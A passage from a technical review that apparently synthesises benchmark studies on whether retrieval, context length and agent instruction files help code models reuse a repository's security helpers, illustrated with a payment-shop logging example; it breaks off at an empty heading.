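The most relevant evidence supports copying and recognition by name, because Yu and colleagues changed one element of a real repository's context and attacked the resulting code. The evidence for copying is stronger, since its effect was twice as large as that of recognition by name and the test with irrelevant code ruled out distraction. Experiments also support training habit as a general cause, but they mainly used factual questions and small models given false statements about Python. None of these studies provides experimental support for the idea that training on tests makes models bypass helpers.

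The two effects measured in repositories also seem too small to explain the whole problem. Agents left the safeguard unused in 41% of the runs where they saw it, while one insecure example increased exploitable code by 6.3 points and a neutral name reduced secure code by 3.1 points. These figures measure different things, and several examples might have a larger effect than one, but habit probably accounts for a good part of the remainder. A direct test would put `log_event` in the context, remove every plain logger call from the surrounding code and count how often the model still writes `logging.error`.

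## Does retrieving code from the repository increase reuse?

Retrieval can help a model call a project's ordinary functions, but most kinds do little to help it use safeguards. In CASE-BENCH, eleven methods designed to help models write working code changed the share of secure code by −1.1 to +3.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A method that follows data through the program raised the share by a statistically significant 5.5 points.

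### How each kind of retrieval chooses code

A retrieval method searches the repository for pieces that match a query and adds the best matches to the context until it reaches a length limit. Whether it retrieves a safeguard depends largely on the choice of query.

The payment shop's old refund function might look like this:

```python
def refund(p: Payment) -> str:
    try:
        gateway.refund(p.token.reveal(), p.amount)
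    except Declined as err:
        logging.error("refund %s failed for %s: %s",
                      p.id, p.email, err.code)
        return "failed"
    return "refunded"
```

A newer subscription feature calls `log_event` correctly. A tool now has to choose code to help a model fill the gap in `charge`.

Similarity search looks for code that resembles the code around the gap. In *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measure resemblance with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that two pieces of code share by the number of distinct words in the two together. Not counting text in quotation marks, the part of `charge` above the gap has 14 distinct words and `refund` has 20. They share 13, for a score of 0.62 (13/21). The definition of `log_event` shares only `def` and `str` with `charge`,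 for a score of 0.07 (2/30). Other methods give rare words more weight or compare embeddings, but `refund` would probably still rank first because it does nearly the same job as `charge`.

Import-based retrieval reads the import statements in the current file and collects the definitions they refer to. If the payment file already imports `log_event`, this method finds it. Otherwise it finds `Payment` and, if it follows that type's imports, perhaps `Secret`. Deng and colleagues point out that a file usually has no import for a project function it has never used. The method therefore tends to fail at the first use of a helper, when its definition would be most useful to the model.

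The model can also write a draft answer first, with whatever context it has, and the tool then uses that draft as the query to find similar code. In the shop, the draft would probably contain a plain logger call. Adding the words of that call to the query raises the score to 0.86 for `refund` but only 0.12 for `log_event`, so the search would return more of the idiom that the model already tends to use.

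An agent chooses its own search terms, so what it finds depends on whether it searches for the standard call or for the project's own logging functions.

Data-flow retrieval follows values through the program. In CASE-BENCH, it works as follows:

1. It finds untrusted values that reach the gap and sensitive operations that depend on the gap's result.
2. It collects the paths between them, going no further than two function calls away.
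3. It adds the *guards* on those paths, which are the conditions that decide whether the program reaches the operation. In web applications, it also connects each request to the form that sends it.
4. It puts the shortest paths first, each with its guards ahead of the other code.

If it finds no path, it adds nothing to the context. That would probably happen in the shop, because the sensitive operation is the log call, which the model hasn't written yet, and no later code depends on its result. `mask_email` also isn't a guard in this sense, because it changes a value instead of deciding whether code runs. A version for logging would have to trace where the rest of the program sends customers' email addresses. It would find the masked path through `log_event`, but also the unmasked one in `refund`.

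### Thirteen methods on the same tasks

Yu and colleagues rebuilt 13 retrieval methods in a common system and gave six models the code that each method chose, with a limit of 8,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read). The table shows the change in percentage points compared with giving the model only the target file.

| What the method adds | Methods | Working code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
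| More of the current file | 2 | +0.5 to +0.9 | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Similar code | 3 | +3.4 to +8.2 | −1.1 to +2.8 |
| Imported and related definitions | 3 | −4.8 to −0.5 | −0.8 to +0.7 |
| Code found with a draft answer | 1 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| Code chosen by an agent's searches | 2 | −1.9 to +6.9 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
| Security knowledge from outside the project | 1 | +1.9 | +4.2 |
| Code and guards along the data's path | 1 | +4.3 | +5.5 |

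One of the three import-based methods also ranks its definitions by similarity, and Yu and colleagues group it with the similarity methods.

The method that produced the most working code raised the share of working code by 8.2 points, but 72% of that gain was exploitable. Another similarity method raised the share of working code by 3.4 points and the share of working but exploitable code by 4.5, so the share that was both working and secure fell slightly. A team that chose its retrieval method by how many tests the code passes could easily choose one that is bad for security.

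After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the data-flow method differed significantly from the target file alone. The method that adds outside security knowledge came close to significance. The best of the other eleven methods, in which Claude Code selects the code, gained 3.7 points, which Yu and colleagues would consider large enough to matter in practice. The study could easily have missed an effect that small, so some of these methods may well help a little. The data-flow method's lead over a generic security reminder or unrelated security code wasn't significant.

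Dividing the tasks by what a secure solution needs makes the differences between methods clearer. When the solution needs a function from the project, Claude Code's selection gained 6.4 points and the data-flow method 6.8. When it depends on a rule specific to the repository, Claude Code's selection gained only 0.8 points, or about five more secure results in 666 attempts, while the data-flow method gained 7.4 points, or about 49 more. This breakdown is exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap on repository-specific rules is wide.

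Most of the data-flow method's benefit seems to come from the guards. When Yu and colleagues removed the guards from the context but kept the rest of the path, the method's gain on three models fell from 6.0 points to 1.2. Even with the guards, its gain was less than half the gain from safeguards that experts had selected by hand.

On access control, 9.3% of attempts were secure with code retrieved from the repository, compared with 3.1% with outside security knowledge. On memory safety, outside knowledge did slightly better, at 21.8% to 19.9%, presumably because a generic bounds check works in most projects.

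### Why similarity search misses safeguards

Yu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the queries. A query built from the target code and the task description captures what the new code should do, but not which rule it must follow. The safeguard is often in a central file that looks nothing like the new code, while unprotected code for a similar feature closely resembles it.

The retrieved contexts fit this explanation. The relevant safeguard was present in only 22% of the contexts that Claude Code selected and 19% of those from the best similarity method for GPT-5.4. On tasks where the repository contained an insecure example, 36% of Claude Code's contexts and 41% of the similarity method's contexts included one.

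The order of the retrieved code may matter too. In the OpenEMR task, Claude Code selected the patient overview page, which had the right permission check, but ranked it below the unprotected sister pages. Only three of the 18 attempts with that context were secure.

Similarity search can also work well, as it did when it found the check for zero dimensions in libjpeg-turbo. Its usefulness depends on what the similar code contains. If the shop replaced the plain logger call in `refund` with `log_event`, the same search would return a good example instead of a bad one.

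### A second test, mostly on log injection

*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of retrieval on 105 Java tasks from 30 repositories. Log injection accounts for 56% of the tasks, so the benchmark is closer to the shop's problem than most, although log injection involves unescaped text rather than unmasked personal data.

Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each wrote one function per task from a description that didn't mention security. The prompt barred them from adding helper functions of their own, so secure code had to call existing functions or do the work inside the function. The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 525 attempts:

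| Retrieval | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 27 |
| Shared words, with rare words weighted more | 100 | 33 |
| Similar embeddings | 94 | 29 |
| Data flow | 75 | 25 |

The first two kinds of retrieval added 32 and 26 working solutions, but only six and two secure ones. The gains in secure solutions are so small that they could easily be due to chance, so these results support CASE-BENCH's finding that similarity search mainly improves functionality.

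The result for data flow differs from CASE-BENCH's, where data-flow retrieval did best. The retrieved code probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' method returns functions on a path that CodeQL, a program-analysis tool, had reported as vulnerable. Such a path presumably has no adequate guard, and CASE-BENCH's method lost most of its benefit without the guards. In 37 of the tasks, the data also goes straight from its source to the risky operation, which leaves little on the path to retrieve. Wang and colleagues' own explanation is that the narrow selection leaves out utility functions and class structure that a working solution needs.

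The two benchmarks also judge security differently. For RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues scanned the code with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that examines code without running it. They accepted whatever it didn't flag and had language models review its warnings. For CASE-BENCH, Yu and colleagues ran exploits against the code. They also tried static analysis, which missed 40% of the code that their exploits broke and ranked the retrieval methods rather differently. The counts of secure code in RealSec-bench are therefore less certain than those in CASE-BENCH.

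### When the model already has the right functions

Retrieval can do no better than deliver everything the solution needs. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* describes a benchmark, RepoExec, that starts from this position. Each of its 355 Python tasks comes with the project functions, classes and variables that a reference solution uses. The *dependency invocation rate* is the share of these that the new code also uses:

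*rate = (provided dependencies that the new code uses) / (all provided dependencies)*

Suppose a reference solution for a new payment feature uses `gateway`, `Secret` and `log_event`. A model's code calls `gateway`, but declares the token as `str` and logs with `logging.error`. It reuses one of the three, so its rate is 1/3. This measure counts the missing `Secret`, which the reuse rate in RepoReuse does not, but neither measure detects misuse.

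The benchmark dates from 2024, although a later version added models such as DeepSeek-R1. With complete definitions in the context, instruction-tuned models used 57% to 81% of the dependencies, and models without instruction tuning used 43% to 62%. The latter sometimes rewrote functions that were in the prompt, even when the resulting code worked. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 81%, but only 37% of its solutions passed the tests.

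The prompt format changed these rates considerably. One format placed the dependencies above the unfinished function, and the other framed the task as an instruction. For the five strongest models, the instruction format lowered the reuse rate by 6 to 21 points. The share of solutions that passed the tests changed by less than five points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would hardly have noticed the loss of reuse.

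Further training on functions shown together with their dependencies also increased reuse. The share of dependencies used by four models rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, while their pass rates rose by no more than about one point. The dependencies were in the context both before and after the extra training, so this gives some support to the idea that models bypass helpers partly because of habits learned in training.

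These models are old, and newer ones probably reuse more of the code they receive, but the RepoReuse results suggest the problem persists.

### Finding a helper without an import

Deng and colleagues tried to find a project's functions when neither similar code nor an import statement leads to them. Their system lists every function in the project. For each one, it uses fixed rules to generate a few typical calls, and a model writes a short description of what the function does.

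To complete a line, a model first writes a draft. The system compares the draft's first line with the typical calls, and a description of the whole draft with the descriptions of the functions. It then gives the model the best matches and similar code for a second attempt.

One of their examples involves logging. A class in corenet, a machine-learning library, needed a list of log writers. After an ordinary search with a draft, the model wrote code to read the list from the program's options and then repeated the same line over and over. The project already had a function for this, `get_log_writers`, and the model wrote the correct call when given information about it. The first draft was wrong, but it showed what the code was meant to do, which is enough for a search by description.

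The same approach seems promising for the shop. A draft that logs a failed payment shares few words with `log_event` but has a similar purpose. The function search also covers only the project's own functions, so old calls to `logging.error` can't push `log_event` down the list. But the system also adds similar code, and its search for that code would probably still return `refund`.

To test the system, Deng and colleagues took 200 lines from each of 20 recent Python and Java projects. If a line was the file's first use of code from another file, they removed the import that would have revealed the answer. They also excluded lines that appeared word for word elsewhere in the project, so a model couldn't succeed by copying one.

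Across this benchmark and an older one, the share of completions that exactly matched the original line was 5.91 percentage points higher with the system than with the best existing method. Judging by the reported relative improvement, that is a rise from roughly 26% to 32%. The share with the right names was 6.26 points higher. Adding only the function search to existing methods raised exact matches by 7.77 points and correct names by 8.50 points on average.

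These results are good evidence that better retrieval increases reuse of ordinary helpers. However, they come from single-line completions that researchers scored by comparing text, so a different but equally good line would count as wrong. In the shop, the score would at least distinguish `log_event` from `logging.error`.

### Retrieving a call along with the definition

A model that has found the right function may still call it incorrectly. *TICoder* (Nan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which the new code must load an application's settings and hide sensitive values such as passwords and tokens, including those nested inside other settings.

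The example repository has more than one redaction function. A search that compares only descriptions finds one that isn't strict enough. Comparing the code as well finds the right function, but the model then has to choose its `redact_mode`. An existing function, `internal_prepare`, shows how the project sets it. Without that example, the model might pick the right function and still leave values exposed.

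TICoder first uses one model to plan the work from the task description and the tests, and a second to score the plan and give feedback for improving it. It then finds functions for each step by comparing both their descriptions and their code. Next, it looks up where the repository calls those functions, groups calls with a similar structure, and keeps the ones that make the task description easiest for a model to predict. The code-generating model has the functions, the selected calls and the tests in its context.

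TICoder improved on the best competing methods by an average of 11.52% across two benchmarks and three models. That figure is for the whole system, so we can't determine from it how much the example calls contributed. It also doesn't measure safe redaction.

The tests would help less in the shop, because a plan based on them wouldn't include masking. The example calls are more useful, as long as they come from the subscription feature rather than `refund`.

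### What to retrieve about a helper

A helper's definition is the easiest part to retrieve, and a model often doesn't need all of it. RepoExec also tested 13 models with only function signatures, which give each function's name and parameters but not its code. The models' dependency invocation rates ranged from 8 points lower to 2 points higher than with complete definitions. But the signature of `log_event` doesn't include the field name that triggers the masking.

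A correct call provides that information in one line:

```python
log_event("subscription_failed", id=s.id, email=s.email)
```

It also shows that the project uses this logger for failed transactions. This is probably the most useful line to retrieve for the shop's request. Because models copy bad examples too, Yu and colleagues recommend checking retrieved code for the required safeguard before giving it to a model. The shop's tool could discard any example that passes customer data to the standard logger, unless the example comes from the safeguards file.

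The rule matters most when the new code handles data that no earlier call has logged. If the next request is to include the customer's phone number, a model that has seen the subscription call might assume that `log_event` masks phone numbers too. The line `RULES = {"email": mask_email}` shows that it doesn't. A tool for the shop should retrieve that line along with the correct call, even if it has to leave out some similar code to make room.

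## Does a longer context help or hurt?

A longer context makes secure code slightly more likely at first, but the gain shrinks as the added code includes more bad examples. In CASE-BENCH, Yu and colleagues varied how much code a similarity method could add to the prompt. The secure rate rose from 13.5% with only the target file to 16.6% at 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% at 32,000.

The median project in CASE-BENCH has 86,000 lines and 1.1 million tokens, or about 13 tokens per line, so 8,000 tokens is roughly 600 lines of code.

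### Three things that grow together

As a tool adds code to the context, the context is more likely to include the safeguard, but it also contains more irrelevant text and more insecure examples. The safeguard should raise the secure rate and the insecure examples should lower it, so the rate could rise and then fall even if irrelevant text had no effect.

In the shop's example, the invented odds start at 200 to 1 against `log_event`. Each call to it in the context multiplies the odds in its favor by 20, and each plain call divides them by five. Suppose a search returns the old refund function first, then three newer features, then three more old functions.

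| Context limit | Calls to `logging.error` | Calls to `log_event` | Chance of project's logger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 1 | 3 | 89% |
| 32,000 tokens | 4 | 3 | 6% |

The changes in CASE-BENCH were far smaller, but its contexts changed in a similar way. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts with an insecure exemplar rose from 41% to 90%, presumably among the 74 tasks whose repositories contain one. The longer contexts also included more of the project functions that the developers' fix uses, so a lack of useful code doesn't explain the decline.

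Yu and colleagues also report that the contexts' "security density" fell from 0.19 to 0.06 when the limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. If this is the share of tokens that bear on security, a context had about 1,500 such tokens at the lower limit and 1,900 at the higher one, so only about 400 of the 24,000 added tokens bore on security.

A two-point decline on three models is small, and the exemplars may not have caused all of it. The best length also depends on the method. Two other methods peaked at 4,000 tokens, while the data-flow method leveled off at 8,000 because it had little more to add.

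Yu and colleagues also filled the context with as much of the repository as would fit, an average of 118,000 tokens, starting from the target file's directory and working outward. Across all six models, 12.1% of attempts were secure, compared with 12.6% with the target file alone. The share of attempts that produced working code rose by 4.0 percentage points, but the share that produced working but exploitable code rose by 4.5.

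These long prompts contained the definitions of 63% of the project functions that the fix uses. The similarity method's prompts contained only 38% at the 8,000-token limit, yet its secure rate was higher, at 15.4%. The data-flow method did better on both measures, with 74% of the definitions and a secure rate of 18.1%. It added only about 4,100 tokens.

### Irrelevant code and the middle of the context

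To test the effect of irrelevant text separately, Yu and colleagues appended between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the context. The share of correct but exploitable code rose by at most 0.9 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points for a single insecure example.

The position of the safeguard mattered more. Placing the safeguard in the middle of a 4,000-token context lowered the secure rate by only 0.6 points, but doing so in a 64,000-token context lowered it by 5.9 points, about half of what the models gained from the expert-selected reference context. Models tend to make better use of information near the beginning or end of a long text, a pattern researchers call *lost in the middle*.

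The two results can both be true because the extra code goes in different places:

```text
Appended code:        [safeguard] [unrelated code ..............]
Safeguard in middle:  [other code .....] [safeguard] [other code .....]
```

Appending code leaves the safeguard near the beginning, while the position experiment puts code on both sides of it. The appended code also stopped at 32,000 tokens, whereas position had its largest reported effect at 64,000. The figures 0.9 and 5.9 are not directly comparable because the measures differ. If a secure result turns into code that doesn't work, the secure rate falls but the share of exploitable code doesn't rise.

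For the shop, this suggests that a tool with room for a lot of retrieved code should put the definition of `log_event` and a correct call to it at the start or end of that code. Both experiments were exploratory, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

### Length without distraction

A longer context can also hurt when the extra text contains nothing to copy or misread. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information needed for a task and the question about it. They checked separately whether the models could still repeat the information word for word. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B repeated the information perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

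The researchers then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and in another test blocked the model from using the filler, but performance still dropped. On short Python tasks with 30,000 blocked tokens between the function's description and the instruction to write it, Mistral 7B's score fell from 34.8% to 26.9% and Llama's from 57.3% to 7.3%. Llama's score fell far less with blank spaces, so the blocking itself may have hurt performance.

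Scores fell less for larger commercial models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on the Python tasks and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8, although Gemini had lost 11.0 with 7,500. The paper gives identical results for Claude on coding and on an arithmetic task, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the relevant information, then gave it only that recitation and the question in a new, short prompt. On math problems of about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The shop could similarly ask a model to quote the repository's rules for logging customer data, then start a new session with just those rules and the request. This would work only if the model picked out `log_event` as relevant, which models often fail to do when the request doesn't mention privacy.

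A long context may also strengthen the habits a model learned in training. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model always answered the same way from memory. They then gave it a passage that supported or contradicted that answer, along with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The longer the context, the more often the model answered from memory despite a contradicting passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the performance gap between supporting and contradicting passages grew to as much as 10 points.

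If code works the same way, each call to `log_event` would do less to raise the odds that the model uses the project's logger in a long context. With the invented odds, two calls in the context gave a 67% chance that it would. If each call multiplied the odds by 10 instead of 20, the chance would be 33%. But Fu and colleagues tested only two small models, on factual questions.

### Do newer models still have these problems?

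On simple questions, the answer's position in the context now matters little for the largest models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, this changed GPT-5.2's score by at most 2.1 points and DeepSeek-V4's by at most 2.7, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions per language, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Twenty documents also contain much less text than a repository.

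*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) suggests that Li and colleagues are too optimistic in describing models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to position effects. Zhang, Huang and colleagues placed a math problem either at the end or in the middle of other text. When the other text consisted of solved problems, three of four recent models scored within 6 points of their usual result at 64,000 tokens, while the fourth lost 32 points.

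When the other text consisted of unanswered problems, all four models did worse with the target problem in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning on, fell from 100% to 68% at only 8,000 tokens. Each condition had only 50 problems, and a model surrounded by unanswered problems may be unsure which one to solve. In an earlier group of five models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. As in CASE-BENCH, similar text seems to hurt more than text in general.

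Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual scores at 8,000 tokens. A tool could try repeating a safeguard in the same way, by placing another correct call to `log_event` just before the request. This differs somewhat from the experiment, in which the researchers moved and repeated the task itself.

Near-matches also lower models' scores in longer contexts. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on word lists of about 128,000 tokens. One task was to find a run of words in alphabetical order. The leading models generally did well on the basic tasks, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions, including lists with runs that were alphabetical except for two swapped words. The refund function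 is a near-match of this kind, since it handles a declined payment correctly except for one log line, though searching a word list is very different from writing code.

Newer studies of code have found mixed results. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the value a test expects, which requires following the program through several files. The table shows how often the first prediction was right with different amounts of retrieved code.

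| Model | 10,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 58.3% |

Tripling the amount of code raised or lowered these scores by no more than about four points. Choosing the right code had a larger effect. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.1% when given 10,000 tokens from the files the test used. These models are old, and their task was to predict a value, which doesn't involve choosing between a repository's helper and a familiar idiom.

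*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that models got notably worse at answering questions about a repository when irrelevant material accompanied the question. This seems to conflict with CASE-BENCH, where unrelated code had a small effect. The results may differ because the two studies count different things as irrelevant. A search through a repository often returns loosely related files that resemble the right one.

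The most striking result is one of the hardest to interpret. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 64,000 tokens of code that included every file they needed to fix a bug. In a single attempt, Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of 100 bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. When run as an agent, GPT-5-nano fixed 31%, typically in sessions of less than 30,000 tokens.

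Length can't explain all of that difference. An agent can run its code and correct mistakes, while many of the single attempts failed because the model got the format of the edit wrong, for example by giving impossible line numbers. Both models are small, and Raju and colleagues don't report any single attempts with a short context, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to length.

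The older effects have therefore weakened in leading models on easy tasks, but not disappeared. CASE-BENCH's position experiment is the best evidence that they still matter for safeguards, because it measures the security of code written for real repositories.

### What larger windows change

A model's *context window* is the most text it can process at once. Only 6% of CASE-BENCH's projects, or about three of 51, fit into 128,000 tokens. *ChainSWE* (2026) lists limits of a million tokens for the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median CASE-BENCH project is slightly larger than that, so at least half of the projects wouldn't fit.

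Models may also use such long inputs poorly. *CorpusQA* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 on questions about collections of documents at 128,000 tokens and 50.7 at a million. Part of that drop could come from harder questions, since a larger collection has more information to combine. At more ordinary lengths, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median fall of 10.4 points across 26 models when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Neither result concerns code, and newer models may do better.

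For a small repository like the shop's, a large window lets the tool include everything, so no search can miss `log_event` or `RULES`. But the context then also contains `refund` and every other old function that logs a customer's address, and the safeguards may be in the middle of it. CASE-BENCH can't show whether including everything helps overall, because few of its repositories fit into the window that Yu and colleagues used. A useful test would compare including the whole of a small repository with including only a few hundred well-chosen lines from it.

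Coding agents benefit less directly from a longer context, because those in CASE-BENCH usually missed the relevant safeguard no matter how much code they read. A larger window lets an agent keep more of what it has read, but it doesn't make the agent search for a safeguard such as a redacting logger.

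## Do written instructions or automatic checks increase reuse?

Specific instructions can increase reuse, but a general reminder to write secure code hardly helps. In RepoReuse, giving an agent a short list of the functions it had written earlier more than doubled how often it called them. Agents follow many of the rules in a repository's instruction files, but they still break rules often enough to matter. An automatic check can catch some of those failures, but there is little evidence yet on how agents respond to a check that requires a particular helper.

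The payment shop could give an agent any of these, from least to most specific:

```text
1. General reminder
   Write secure code.

2. List of helpers
   safeguards.py contains:
   - log_event(event, **fields): writes a log entry, masks emails
   - Secret(value): holds a secret value, prints as [hidden]

3. Rule that names the helper
   Log payment events only with log_event. Pass email addresses
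   as email=, and never call reveal() inside a log call.

4. Part of that rule as an automatic check
   payments.py:1: only safeguards.py may import logging; use log_event
```

### A general reminder

Yu and colleagues also tested a general security instruction in CASE-BENCH, adding it to the target file without any other code from the repository. The table compares the results with those for a *placebo*, the security-themed code from an unrelated project.

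| Added to the target file | Working code | Secure code | Working but exploitable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| Placebo | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| Security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |

The reminder raised the secure rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 34 of 2,610 attempts. It also lowered the share of working code by 1.8 points, or about 47 attempts, because some of the new code rejected legitimate input. More than half of the drop in exploitable code came from code that no longer worked. The reminder's secure rate was one point above the placebo's, below the three-point threshold for practical relevance.

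This isn't surprising, because the reminder contains no information about the repository. It might prompt a model to check the length of a list, but not to look for OpenEMR's `amendment` permission. In the shop, a model with this reminder wouldn't know that `log_event` exists or that the company masks email addresses. It might leave the address out, even if support staff need it.

The reminder experiment didn't include coding agents. A reminder could help them more, by prompting them to search for safeguards, which agents in CASE-BENCH rarely did.

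### A list of existing helpers

Ma and colleagues tested a list of helpers with one model and agent system, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. The agent worked through all 75 chains of tasks under three conditions. In the first condition, requests after the first task contained no note about the agent's earlier functions. In the second, they included the benchmark's usual list of those functions, and in the third, they included the complete source code of the files the agent had written. The functions stayed in the repository in all three conditions.

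| | No note | List | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own functions reused | 30.0% | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| Repository functions read | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Chains with a reimplementation by the fifth task | 89.3% | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Tasks where all tests passed | 30.4% | 30.4% | 27.7% |

The list more than doubled reuse, while the full source didn't increase it. Every request included general advice on reuse, which evidently wasn't enough on its own. But only the list came with an extra sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, so the experiment can't show whether the names, the extra encouragement or both made the difference.

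The two notes also differed in format and content. The one with the source code gave byte counts and checksums, so it looked more like an archive than a set of functions to import. It also gave the agent everything it needed to copy the logic, while the list only showed how to call the functions. A fairer test would add the same encouragement to both notes and present the source code as ordinary modules.

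However, the agent reused the repository's original functions, which weren't on the list, less often with the list (50.5%) than without a note (58.9%). It also opened fewer files, an average of 13.5 per task compared with 27.7. The drop in reuse is probably more than chance. In the first task, where the requests were identical, reuse of these functions differed by only three points across the three conditions. By the fifth task, it was 61.4% without a note and 50.8% with the list.

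The list still seems worthwhile overall. After the first task, the average reference solution calls 2.4 of the agent's own functions and 1.9 of the repository's. At the rates above, the agent would call about 2.6 of these 4.3 functions with the list and 1.8 without it.

Reuse of the listed functions fell from 82.9% in the second task to 58.9% in the fifth, while the list grew from three functions to 12. The longer list may not have caused the drop, because the later tasks were different and the repository contained more of the agent's own code by then.

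The drop in exploration is a reason for the shop to list every safeguard that matters, because an agent that finds `log_event` on the list may be less likely to discover `Secret` if the list omits it. Listing two helpers is easy, but a large company may have hundreds, and someone would have to choose which ones to include.

A list might work less well for a redacting logger, because `log_event` saves the agent far less effort than the functions in the experiment did.

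### How agents load instruction files

A team can put its list or rules in a file that the agent reads automatically. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agent systems look for this file when a session starts, add its text to the model's prompt and keep it there while the agent works. The file is usually named `AGENTS.md`, but Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`. A project can have both, with one referring to the other.

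Some rules can apply to only part of a repository. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) notes that Claude Code also reads `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders when it works with files in those folders. The shop could therefore put its logging rule in the payments folder, where a session about the website's layout wouldn't load it.

When an instruction file loads automatically, the agent doesn't have to search for the helpers named in it. Searching was the step at which agents in CASE-BENCH most often failed. If the shop's file names `log_event`, the agent has that name from the start of every session.

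Few teams seem to use instruction files to encourage models to reuse a repository's safety types and helpers. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files, which often covered architecture and build commands but rarely security.

### How often agents follow the rules

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) recorded which commands agents ran with and without instruction files. They tested four combinations of model and agent system on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written such files.

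Agents used a repository-specific tool an average of 2.5 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. Some of the unmentioned tools may have been irrelevant to the project, so this difference probably overstates the effect of mentioning a tool. But agents also used more repository-specific tools when the file was present than when the researchers had removed it, so the files did change their behavior.

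These tools are command-line programs, such as a project's package manager. Using one is like calling a helper, because the agent uses the project's choice instead of a common default. But running the wrong command often produces an error, whereas calling the wrong logger doesn't.

McMillan measured compliance in the code itself. His instruction file required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. Claude Code then worked on five programming tasks in a TypeScript web project, and a program checked its functions for the comment. The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, including tests with other models and a second project.

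Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. In the reference condition, where a single 250-line file stated the rule near the top, 67.7% did. The agent therefore responded to the rule but still left the comment out of almost a third of the functions, even though adding it took one short line and no judgment.

McMillan then varied the file:

| What varied | Range tested | Functions that followed the rule |
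|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule | Top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these changes had a statistically detectable effect. A further analysis favored no effect for length and contradiction, but position and the number of files could still have effects of less than about six points.

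The result on length conflicts with Anthropic's advice, quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, to keep files under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. McMillan's longest file had 500 lines, so files much longer than that could still cause problems, as very long contexts did in CASE-BENCH.

The programming task affected compliance far more than the layout of the file did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a small button component, 71.3% when it built an analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing old code, which is too little evidence to conclude that such work generally lowers compliance. If it does, that would be worrying for established projects.

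While analyzing the data, McMillan noticed that compliance tended to fall as a session went on. Each additional function came with 5.6% lower odds of following the rule. At that rate, a 70% chance of following it would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. The decline was steep for the analytics page, but a task to add a login system showed no overall decline. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, so many failures happened early.

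McMillan hadn't planned this analysis, and he says other researchers should replicate the finding. Compliance also trended downward in a second project and with a second model. If the decline is real, a team that asks for one log line would probably see better compliance than a team that asks for a whole payment system in a single session.

The absolute rates are hard to apply to a redacting logger. The rule about `// @tracked` covers every function, while the shop's rule applies only when the agent writes a log call. The agent therefore has to recognize that the rule is relevant, then use the right field name and keep the token wrapped. But the shop's repository contains correct calls to imitate, and `log_event` has an obvious purpose. Ouatiti and colleagues found much lower compliance with real logging rules, though with older models.

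### Following a rule and solving the task

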